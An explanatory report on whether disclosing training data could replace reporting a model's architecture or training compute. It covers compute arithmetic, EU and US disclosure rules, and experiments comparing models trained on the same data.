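# Whether training data disclosure can substitute for model architecture or compute reporting

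## What training data, architecture and compute reports contain

A training data disclosure is a developer's statement to the public or a regulator, at any level of detail, about the data used to train an AI model. Developers may also report a model's architecture, which is the design of its network, and its training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Laws in Europe and the United States now call for some or all of this information. Some researchers argue that the data almost entirely determine how a model behaves, and that the architecture and training algorithm hardly matter. If they are right, a regulator might ask only for documentation of datasets. In this report, substitution means dropping one report because another answers the same question precisely enough and in a form that someone can check.

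The researchers' claim is about behavioural convergence, the tendency of separately trained models to give the same outputs to the same inputs, beyond reaching the same average score. A natural test compares same-data models, which share a training dataset but differ in architecture, training algorithm, size or random starting point. Two models that each answer 90% of a test correctly never disagree if they give the same wrong answers to the same questions, but they disagree on 20% of the test if their mistakes fall on different questions. Prediction disagreement measures this as the share of inputs on which two models give different answers or, for numerical outputs, the average distance between them.

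### How developers make a model

Training a language model takes data, an architecture, an optimiser and compute. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The architecture determines the function's type, its size and how its parts connect. A transformer, the most common type, can draw directly on earlier tokens when it processes each token, whereas a state-space model carries forward a fixed-size summary of them.

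Training starts from random parameter values. The developer feeds in passages from the dataset, the model predicts each next token, and a number called the loss measures how badly it predicted. For language models, the usual loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Loss depends on the data used to measure it, so a low loss on news articles is weak evidence of a low loss on computer code.

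The optimiser is the algorithm that then adjusts the parameters. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), works from each parameter's gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises, and moves the parameter a small step the other way. Adam scales each step by a running record of the parameter's past gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the directions in which it moves. Whichever the developer picks, the cycle of prediction and adjustment repeats over billions or trillions of tokens, and the arithmetic it takes is the training compute. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.)

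Most training happens in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large corpus. Later stages, called post-training, shape the model with worked examples, feedback from people or other models, or reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that score well. Both pre-training and post-training may use synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produced. A list of the websites behind the pre-training corpus therefore discloses only part of the training data.

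### Counting training compute

Compute, model size and the amount of data are tied together by simple arithmetic. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, start from the cost of processing one token. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the network adds the product to a sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. The backward pass, which works out the gradients, costs about twice as much: one multiplication and addition per parameter to carry the error back to the previous layer, and another to obtain the parameter's own gradient. So

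C ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP. The optimiser's own arithmetic barely registers, because it runs once per batch of tokens, and a batch in a large training run may hold millions.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) work through several cases. One is a transformer with 3.8 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

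C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The formula can be solved for any of its three quantities, so any two give a fair estimate of the third, and to that extent one of them is redundant. Compute and parameter count give the number of training tokens (D ≈ C / 6N, here 3.3 trillion), and compute and token count give the number of parameters (N ≈ C / 6D, here 3.8 billion).

However, knowing only a model's parameter count, training tokens or compute isn't enough to calculate the other two. A regulator could not distinguish two of the Commission's other examples by token count alone, because both were trained on 36 trillion tokens. One has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while the other has 1.7 billion parameters and took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

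The compute estimate depends on how D and N are counted. D includes every token the model processes, even repeats. In another of the Commission's examples, the developer made 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion. A data disclosure that gave the dataset's size but not the number of passes would make the compute estimate 164 times too low. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, and Erben and colleagues count only those in N. If a model has 400 billion parameters but activates 40 billion at a time, using the total makes the compute estimate ten times too high.

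The approximation is good when used with the right inputs. Its main omission is attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, which takes more compute as the passage gets longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware, without reference to data or architecture, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. The European Commission applies this method to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours. If each chip has a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. Providers may use either method if they judge the result accurate to within 30%, and they must document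 their assumptions.

The legal compute figure can be larger than 6ND for the final training run. For the EU's most advanced tier of models, the European Commission counts compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes compute used for failed experiments, model evaluations and training a "parent" model from which a smaller one learns.

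### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires two kinds of disclosure about training data, one public and one confidential. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, every provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as large language models do) must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The provider fills in a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the template, providers describe public and private datasets, data scraped from online sources, user data and synthetic data, along with some of the processing, such as the removal of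 illegal content. The summary is meant to help people exercise their rights, including copyright and data protection rights. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out to assess how informative the published summaries are.

The confidential part is much broader. Article 53 also obliges providers to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request and must treat as confidential. *Annex XI* of the Act lists the minimum contents:

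- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the design of the training process, including its methods, the key choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for (the choice of optimiser would naturally belong here);
- the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned them, and the methods for detecting unsuitable sources and biases;
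- the computational resources, for example in FLOP, and the training time;
- the known or estimated energy consumption.

Providers of the most advanced models also report their evaluation results and, where applicable, describe adversarial testing, fine-tuning and the wider system architecture.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from keeping the technical documentation, unless the model falls in the most advanced tier, but must still publish the data summary. This is the closest European law comes to requiring data disclosure alone, but Article 53 grants the exemption only if the parameters and the information on the architecture are already public. Anyone can then count the parameters and, given the number of training tokens, estimate the compute.

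The Act also uses compute to decide whom its rules cover. *Article 51*, again in the European Commission's text of July 2026, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, above which the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and places it in the tier with "systemic risk". Providers of models in that tier must evaluate them, assess and mitigate large-scale risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines gives a provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses the threshold, or once it becomes known that it will. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than the law presumes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

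The lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the guidelines, not the Act, and it has exceptions. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A system that only transcribes speech does not qualify even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still qualifies. The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model a provider in its own right only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

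These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office began enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that the recent "AI Omnibus" amendments postponed rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date. The Office can demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Experts and EU governments have pressed for the 10^25 threshold to be revised. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated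 regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a revision, and the July text keeps the original number.

### What American law requires

In the United States, the legislation comes from the states. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers only training data. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) counts 12 categories of required disclosure, including the data's sources, its intellectual property status and whether it includes personal information. Developers must post this publicly as a high-level summary. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model. The developer xAI has challenged the law in court.

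California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must publish a transparency report with each new release and report critical safety incidents; those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. This is ten times the EU threshold, so Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU threshold but below the two states'. Both state laws use training compute to decide which developers have duties concerning safety practices, but neither requires developers to publish the compute figure.

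Congress could override much of this. A June 2026 House draft by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft as applying to laws "targeting the development of AI models". That phrase seems to cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it is less clear whether it covers AB 2013. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state rules to survive the November midterm elections and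 suggests the elections could bring a federal standard.

### Existing law keeps the reports side by side

| Rule | Data | Architecture | Compute | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Public summary; fuller description on request | On request, in confidence | Amount on request, in confidence; 10^23 FLOP indicates scope | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
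| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | As above | As above, plus system architecture where applicable | As above; presumption and notification above 10^25 FLOP | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Public, 12 categories | Not required | Not required | In force |
| California SB 53 | Not required | Not required | 10^26 operations sets scope | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | Not required | 10^26 operations sets scope | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

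None of these rules lets a developer disclose training data in place of architecture or compute. California's AB 2013 requires only data disclosure, but the state's SB 53 depends on a compute count. The EU collects all three, and Annex XI lists data and compute next to each other. A regulator who replaced compute reporting with better dataset documentation would depart from current practice and would still need a way to tell which models exceed 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

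The Annex allows one substitution. A provider that does not know how much energy a model consumed may base the figure on the computational resources used. The drafters accepted compute in place of measured energy because a known physical relation connects the two.

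## Deciding what a report is for before replacing it

To replace architecture or compute reports with data disclosure, a regulator would need a similarly dependable relation between a model's training data and whatever the regulator hoped to learn. *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, a short blog post by James Betker (2023), makes the boldest claim that such a relation exists. Betker, who had spent almost a year training generative models at OpenAI, wrote that nearly all models trained on one dataset converge "to the same point" given enough parameters and training time.

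The post's examples are image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Betker reported that large diffusion models built from convolutions (filters that each process a small patch of the image) produce the same images as generators built on transformers, and that models that generate an image piece by piece produce the same images as diffusion models. Betker concluded that behaviour depends on the dataset and "nothing else", and that the architecture, optimiser and other settings are only means of using compute efficiently to approximate the data.

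The post contains no measurements. A reader can't tell how many models the impression was based on, or how similar two images had to be for Betker to count them as the same. The claim also depends on model size and training compute, since it applies only given "enough weights and training time." To apply it to a particular model, a reader would first need to know whether the model was big enough and trained for long enough, which a list of datasets would not show.

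### Betker's narrower claim

The post was still circulating in April 2024, when Willison (2024) quoted its central passage on a software blog. On Hacker News, a technology forum, Betker faced the objection that tokens in a plain network without attention cannot influence one another, so no amount of data would make it match a transformer. Betker agreed that architecture matters in such a case and restated the claim to cover the typical responses of two networks that have the same basic components, are both sufficiently large, and are trained for long enough on the same dataset.

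Betker also proposed a test with two pairs of models. The first pair is a transformer and Mamba, a state-space model, both trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The second is two transformers, one trained on the Pile and the other on Reddit comments. Training continues until all the models reach the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Betker would bet heavily that the average responses would be nearly identical within the first pair and differ a good deal within the second.

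Another participant found this circular, since a Mamba model trained to be as good as a transformer will be as good as a transformer. That objection is a little unfair, because models with equal scores can still give different answers, so the bet could be lost. But matching the scores does remove differences in capability, one of the main things a regulator might want to know about. If one architecture needed ten times the compute to reach the common score, the test would not record the difference.

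It is also unclear what "the same basic components" means. Mamba has no attention, yet Betker grouped it with the transformer. In the same discussion, Betker treated comparing a convolutional network with a transformer as an unequal comparison, although the 2023 post had used such a pair as evidence. Without a rule for which architectures are comparable, a regulator would have to ask developers for the architecture to find out whether the claim applied.

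If Betker won the bet, it would show that swapping the Pile for Reddit changes typical responses more than swapping a transformer for Mamba does. That would be useful to know, but the choice of architecture could still matter. The bet also concerns average responses, so its result would provide little evidence about rare ones, which are often what a safety regulator worries about.

### The policy case for looking at data

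In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) object to rules that identify risky models by parameter count or training compute. They argue that these rules set different thresholds, and that efficiency improvements will let more capable models stay below them. More relevant to substitution is their argument that small models with the right data can match much larger ones on particular tasks.

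The paper's main example is image segmentation, in which a model marks the region of a picture that belongs to a given object. The score, mean intersection-over-union, is the area where the model's region and the correct region overlap, divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over many examples. On the RefCOCO benchmark, Google's PaliGemma scored 73.4 with 3 billion parameters. UniLSeg, from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, scored 81.7 with 170 million. The smaller model scored 8.3 points higher (a figure caption in the paper gives 9.4) with about one-eighteenth of the parameters.

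This is good evidence that parameter count alone is a poor guide to skill at a particular task, but it isn't evidence that data made the difference. Separate teams built the two models with different architectures and training data, and PaliGemma is a broad vision-language model while UniLSeg specialises in segmentation. To separate the effects of architecture and data, someone would have to train both architectures on both datasets and compare the scores.

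A second example offers stronger evidence. Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters does much worse than OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at answering questions, but Gupta and colleagues cite work in which it overtook GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning designed for use with retrieved documents. Llama's architecture and size stayed the same while its training changed, so the improvement suggests that the right data can make up for a lack of size. To show that nothing else matters, though, researchers would have to hold the data fixed and vary the rest.

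To show how quickly efficiency improves, Gupta and colleagues compare image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard set of labelled photographs. In less than a year, the best accuracy rose from 81.8% to 84.4% while the computation fell by 42%, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion operations. (These figures are almost certainly for classifying one image, since training such a model would take far more.) The dataset was the same throughout, so the improvement came from better designs and training methods. The results therefore also count against replacing architecture reports with training data disclosure.

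The paper's most direct argument for the primacy of data concerns stages of learning. A language model must first become fluent, which means learning the grammar and structure of its output. Asked what Saturn's rings are made of, a model that isn't yet fluent might reply "rock, water", while a fluent one can explain that they consist of countless particles of ice and rock. Gupta and colleagues suggest that extra parameters bring the largest gains during this stage. They "posit" that a model becomes "data-bound" once it is fluent enough, so that further gains in correctness come mainly from better data and better use of it.

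If this is right, it supports substitution only for models already past the fluency stage. But Gupta and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and do not say where that stage ends. They expect the minimum size to depend on the type of output, and they call for a technical framework that could find the point at which data, rather than size, limits performance on a given task. A regulator would need to know a model's size to tell which side of that point it is on. Their proposed evaluation framework also allows for either cutting a model's parameter count or removing part of its training data when the model looks too risky.

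A simpler argument, which needs no fluency threshold, is that data disclosure could rule out certain behaviours whatever the architecture. If information is missing from the training data, such as the link between a person and their social security number, a model is very unlikely to produce it. Even a model with trillions of parameters may never be able to reason about the design of chemical weapons if it is trained only on Shakespeare.

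Training data disclosure works best for specific facts. Gupta and colleagues distinguish retrieval, where a model returns information it has seen, from derivation, where it combines separate pieces into something new. A model given one introductory textbook on physics and another on chemistry might work out how to build a toy rocket, even though neither book explains it. A regulator who read the list of textbooks would know that the model had seen the relevant material, but not whether it could combine it.

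They also use "data" to mean more than training data. The term includes everything a model encounters in deployment, such as a user's prompt or a company database that the model searches before answering. Even a perfect description of the training set could leave out much of what they mean by data.

Gupta and colleagues write that "both" the model and the data define capabilities, call public disclosure of compute beneficial, and conclude that rules about models should expand to focus "additionally" on data. They don't ask regulators to replace one kind of report with the other, so the paper doesn't support a data-only rule.

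### Other data-centred proposals

Much of the later work also treats data as an addition. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) describe 15 mechanisms in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* and concentrate on five. These include mandatory dataset reporting by developers and their data vendors, filtering out malicious content, securing datasets better, and making vendors check who their customers are. They acknowledge that data is difficult to govern because many people can use the same data at once, copying is easy, and models can increasingly generate more.

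In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) gives data greater priority, with the slogan "Govern the data before the model", and relies on Gupta and colleagues for the point about small models. Singhal still includes compute because outsiders can detect and measure the computing power that frontier training requires, while data are hard to police. Compute reveals that training took place but not which data the developer used, so Singhal concludes that the two kinds of oversight must work together.

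*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a model in which the advantage of very large systems shrinks over time, until actors with little money or compute can also reach frontier capability. Restricting compute may then fail, and the paper names data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as possible new targets for regulation. A rule limited to data would miss the other two. Data also may not be a more reliable target than compute. Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that synthetic data could weaken the governance of both.

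The title of *Data-Centric Governance* (McGregor and Hostetler, 2023) can mislead here, because the term refers to turning requirements into datasets for testing a system. If the requirement is fairness, for example, a company might define it as equal error rates across demographic groups, collect test data for each group, and measure the errors before release and after every change. This approach tests the system's behaviour directly, so it doesn't depend on any theory about how training data shape that behaviour. A company could adopt it in full without disclosing anything about its training data.

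### What regulators use the reports for

Betker's claim is about behaviour, but regulators also collect reports for other reasons. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists three broad goals: raising awareness of risks, encouraging developers to adopt safer practices, and giving policymakers enough visibility to respond. Under its scheme, developers would report the architecture, compute and data of current and upcoming training runs together, and only to governments. Evaluation results and incident records would also go to other developers and independent experts. Breaking these goals into smaller jobs, each with a question that a report could answer, makes it easier to judge a substitution.

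One purpose of a report is to help decide whom a rule covers. The regulator needs to know this early, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that a compute threshold can prompt an audit before the training run starts. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, also favour compute as a first filter. In their preliminary ratings, data and compute both get a "medium" for correlation with risk, but compute scores higher on practical criteria such as ease of measurement.

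Another purpose of a report is to forecast capability, meaning what a model will be able to do and how well. Heim and Koessler point out that if a developer has divided a compute budget efficiently between parameters and data, the compute figure indirectly indicates how much data went into training, but not how good the data was. A dataset description might convey the quality but still leave out how large a model the developer trained on it.

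A regulator may also want to explain or predict behaviour, such as why a chatbot insults certain groups or whether it will repeat a common medical myth. Betker's claim is about this purpose, and data disclosure looks most promising here. Gupta and colleagues note that a model trained on the internet can reproduce the bias and toxicity found there, so for an investigator of such behaviour, the obvious place to start is the training data.

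Testing every model from scratch is expensive, so it is useful to apply one model's test results to another. The EU allows this in a limited way under its Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must normally arrange independent external evaluations of systemic-risk models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they may skip these evaluations if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The comparison depends on benchmark performance and on the similarity of other characteristics, such as architecture.

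If a rule let shared training data take the place of shared architecture in that comparison, and the models failed to converge, a model could go without outside tests on which it would have done badly. Similar training might not be enough in any case. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognise that risk assessment should also include, where reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture, the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs.

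Some reports exist to let people enforce their rights. A novelist who suspects that a developer copied her book needs to know what was in the dataset, and the number of parameters doesn't help her. Data disclosure is indispensable here, but it isn't a substitute for architecture or compute reports, because they never served that purpose.

Lastly, reports support investigations after something has gone wrong. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists model recalls among the Commission's enforcement powers. An investigator might search the training data for the source of a harmful answer, or need the architecture and training settings to reproduce the fault. The cause may also lie outside training. Kolt and colleagues want developers to record who was involved in an incident, what caused it and how they responded. Singhal wants incident reports to identify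 who made the relevant decisions, including those who deployed the model or connected it to other tools.

### Three conditions for a substitution

Since these jobs require different answers, one verdict on data disclosure won't do for all of them. For any given job, data disclosure may replace another report if it meets three conditions:

1. Once a regulator knows the data, the other report adds nothing to the answer.
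2. The disclosure is fine-grained enough to provide that answer.
3. Someone other than the developer can check it.

When the job is to predict behaviour, condition 1 amounts to an equation:

P(behaviour | data, architecture, compute) = P(behaviour | data)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability that a model behaves in a certain way, as judged by someone who knows its data, architecture and compute. The right side is the same probability as judged by someone who knows only the data. If the two are equal, reading the architecture and compute reports would never change a prediction already based on the data. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

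Suppose a developer trains a small model and a large one on the same dataset. When users ask for help with a certain dangerous task, the small model gives working instructions 10% of the time and the large one 70% of the time. A regulator who knows only the data, and thinks either size equally likely, should estimate a 40% chance of working instructions. Learning the size should change that estimate to 10% or 70%, so the equation fails. If both models gave working instructions 40% of the time, learning the size would not change the estimate, and the equation would hold for this behaviour.

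The equation doesn't require models trained on the same data to give identical outputs. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting points may produce different answers, but an architecture report would not have predicted which run gave which answer, so a regulator loses nothing by not having the report. The condition is easier to meet than Betker's original claim in this respect, but harder in another, because it has to hold for all the models a rule covers, including any too small or too briefly trained for Betker's claim to apply.

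The mix of models also matters. If every developer used a large transformer of much the same design, architecture reports would add little because they would all be alike. But a regulator who dropped them for that reason could be unprepared for the first developer to try something new. Real models will rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so the practical question is whether the extra report could change the prediction by enough to change a decision.

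For other jobs, the relevant answer takes the place of "behaviour". To decide whether the EU's presumption of systemic risk applies, for instance, the answer is whether training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. For a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the 6ND formula puts the crossing point at

N ≈ 10^25 / (6 × 36 × 10^12) ≈ 4.6 × 10^10

or about 46 billion parameters. Even a full copy of the dataset, with the number of passes through it, would not reveal which side of that line a model was on.

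Condition 2 is needed because a regulator usually sees a summary of the data and not the data themselves. Suppose the equation holds perfectly, so that behaviour depends only on the full dataset. The regulator must still consider every dataset that would fit the summary:

P(behaviour | summary, compute) = Σ P(behaviour | data) × P(data | summary, compute)

The Σ means summing over all those possible datasets. The first factor inside the sum doesn't involve compute, but the second does, because a compute figure makes some datasets more plausible than others. For example, if a summary lists the sources but not how many tokens the developer used, compute and parameter count together give a good estimate of that number. A vague data disclosure can therefore make a compute report more valuable, even if Betker is entirely right about the underlying data.

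Condition 3 matters because a detailed disclosure may be false or incomplete. Heim and Koessler note that outside parties such as cloud companies can verify how much compute a developer used without learning its proprietary details. A regulator that gave up the compute report would lose a figure that outsiders can verify. Singhal complains that current training data rules lack enforcement "that does not rest on the developer's own account".

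## Testing the claim: same-data models compared

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the bet that Betker proposed. The researchers trained transformers and Mamba models on the same text, repeated this with other texts, and compared how well the models predicted the answers to standard tests. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They changed one factor at a time: the data, the architecture, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the model's size, the length of the passages it reads, or the optimiser settings. The data mattered a great deal and the other factors very little, but the quantity they measured is much narrower than behaviour.

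### The loss-to-loss curve

That quantity is the relation between two losses. Take one checkpoint and measure its loss on ordinary text held back from training, then measure it again on a test such as MMLU, counting only the loss on the correct answer. The two numbers give a dot on a graph, with text loss along the bottom and test loss up the side. Both losses usually fall as training goes on, so the dots from a training run trace a curve towards the bottom left. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe it with a shifted power law:

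L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that models of that kind, trained on that dataset, could reach with unlimited parameters and tokens. K and κ set the curve's steepness and bend. With invented values of K = 1.5, κ = 2, E_text = 2 and E_test = 1, a model with a text loss of 3 would have a test loss of 2.5, and one with a text loss of 2.5 would have a test loss of about 1.4. If the same four constants hold for every architecture, anyone who knows a model's text loss can calculate its test loss without knowing how the developer built it.

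The team fitted each curve to between 200 and 800 checkpoints, from models of several sizes and with different random starting points. The formula fitted well, except for some models early in training. To test a factor, the team changed it, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new dots fell on the old curve.

They then measured the area between the old and new curves. Changing the data gave an area of 0.22, eleven times the 0.02 from changing the architecture. Changing the model's size, the passage length or the optimiser settings also gave 0.02, and changing the tokenizer gave 0.01.

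### Mamba and Llama on the same text

The paired results in the table are easier to interpret. They compare a Mamba model with 421 million parameters and a Llama transformer with 417 million, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a set of web pages selected for educational value, C4 is a broader collection of web pages, and the version of the Pile used here leaves out copyrighted text. The average covers five tests: MMLU, two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), and two tests of common sense (HellaSwag and PIQA).

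| Training data | Model | Loss on held-out text from the same dataset | Average test loss | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

Replacing Mamba with Llama changes the average test loss by 0.16, 0.02 or 0.03, depending on the training dataset. Replacing FineWeb-Edu with C4 raises it by 0.87 for Mamba and 0.74 for Llama. The effect on MMLU is larger. Since loss is −ln(p), Mamba's MMLU losses mean that it typically assigns the correct answer a probability of about 12% after training on FineWeb-Edu, 1% after the Pile and 0.6% after C4. Someone who knew only the architecture, size and compute would have had no indication of these differences.

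Results on single tests are less consistent than the average. Among the models trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba had a loss of 5.27 on ARC-Easy and Llama had 5.73, so Mamba typically gave the correct answer about 1.6 times the probability that Llama did. But Llama did better on unfamiliar text from the Pile, with a loss of 3.89 against Mamba's 4.02.

The two architectures also reached the same loss on their own kind of text after the same number of tokens. This makes the comparison clean, but neither architecture was more efficient here, so the pairs hardly needed the extra training that Betker allowed for in his bet.

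### Limits of the experiment

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained small models, with at most 420 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has almost a thousand times as many. To reach larger sizes, they added models that other groups had released, the biggest with 20 billion parameters. These followed clear trends too, although some had too few checkpoints to fit a curve.

Small models also do badly on many of the tests. A Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat random guessing on ARC-Challenge, yet the formula described its loss there just as well. The authors reasonably count this in the formula's favour, since the formula works before a skill appears. But two models can share a curve on a test that neither can do, so for a regulator the shared curve is weak evidence about dangerous skills that only larger models have.

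The summary figure of 0.02 for "optimiser" reflects only differences in AdamW's settings. The team meant to compare Adam with AdamW, a variant that shrinks the parameters slightly as a separate step, but most of the Adam runs failed to converge and the team dropped them. The remaining runs used AdamW with different step sizes, schedules and amounts of shrinkage. The comparison included neither SGD nor Muon. The failed runs also show that, in a given set-up, whether a dataset produces a working model may depend on the optimiser.

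Architecture may also matter more than the figure of 0.02 implies. Some of the released models fell noticeably off the curve for their training data. Unlike the team's own models, they used weight tying, which uses the same parameters to read input tokens and predict output tokens. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest this as an explanation but do not test it. They also cite work by Saunshi and colleagues in which a model that gained layers during training had a quite different relationship between loss and accuracy. A description of the training data would not reveal weight tying or the addition of layers.

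Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that architectures trained on the same data may learn very similar representations, but they call it an open question whether the shared curves imply similar behaviour.

### The training paths of image classifiers

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment that compared predictions directly. The team trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They varied the architecture, size, optimiser (Adam and two forms of SGD), step size, batch size and random starting point, among other things. They saved each network at about 70 points in training, producing 151,407 snapshots.

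To compare networks with different numbers of parameters, they placed all of them in a "prediction space". A classifier gives each image ten probabilities that add up to one, so any nine determine the tenth. Nine numbers for each of the 50,000 training images therefore describe all its predictions on the training set, and these 450,000 numbers are the coordinates of one point in the space. An untrained network starts near a point they call "ignorance", where every class gets 10% on every image. A perfect network sits at "truth", where the correct class always gets 100%. Training moves a network along a path from near ignorance towards truth.

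The distance between two networks u and v is

d(u, v) = −(1/N) × Σ ln( Σ √(p_u × p_v) )

where N is the number of images, the inner sum runs over the classes and the outer sum over the images. Suppose there is one image and only two classes. If both networks give 90% and 10%, the distance is 0. If one gives 90% and 10% and the other 60% and 40%, it is 0.07. If the second reverses the first and gives 10% and 90%, it is 0.51. Averaged over many images, this is prediction disagreement for numerical outputs.

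Mao and colleagues then looked for a few directions that would preserve these distances. Three captured 76% of the structure on the training images, and 50 captured 98%. On the test images, the figures were 63% and 95%. Networks of very different designs thus stayed close to the same low-dimensional surface in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Mao and colleagues suggest this happens because ordinary image data have a simple underlying structure and because all networks start with predictions close to guesses. They also think that different networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last. These results support the idea that data shape how networks learn.

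However, networks can share a surface without being close together on it. When the researchers grouped the training paths by distance, the groups mostly matched the architectures. The optimiser was the second most important factor but had much less effect. Among convolutional networks, the Adam runs formed a group of their own, whereas step size and batch size barely mattered. A large residual network (a convolutional design with shortcuts between layers) followed almost the same path as a small one but got further along it in the same number of updates.

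The architectures also ended up with very different accuracy:

| Architecture | Parameters | Median training error | Median test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large residual network | 43.9 million | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| ConvMixer (convolutional) | 0.6 million | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| AllCNN (convolutional) | 0.4 million | 0.1% | 15.4% |
| Small residual network | 0.3 million | 0.6% | 17.6% |
| Vision transformer | 9.5 million | 0.3% | 32.7% |
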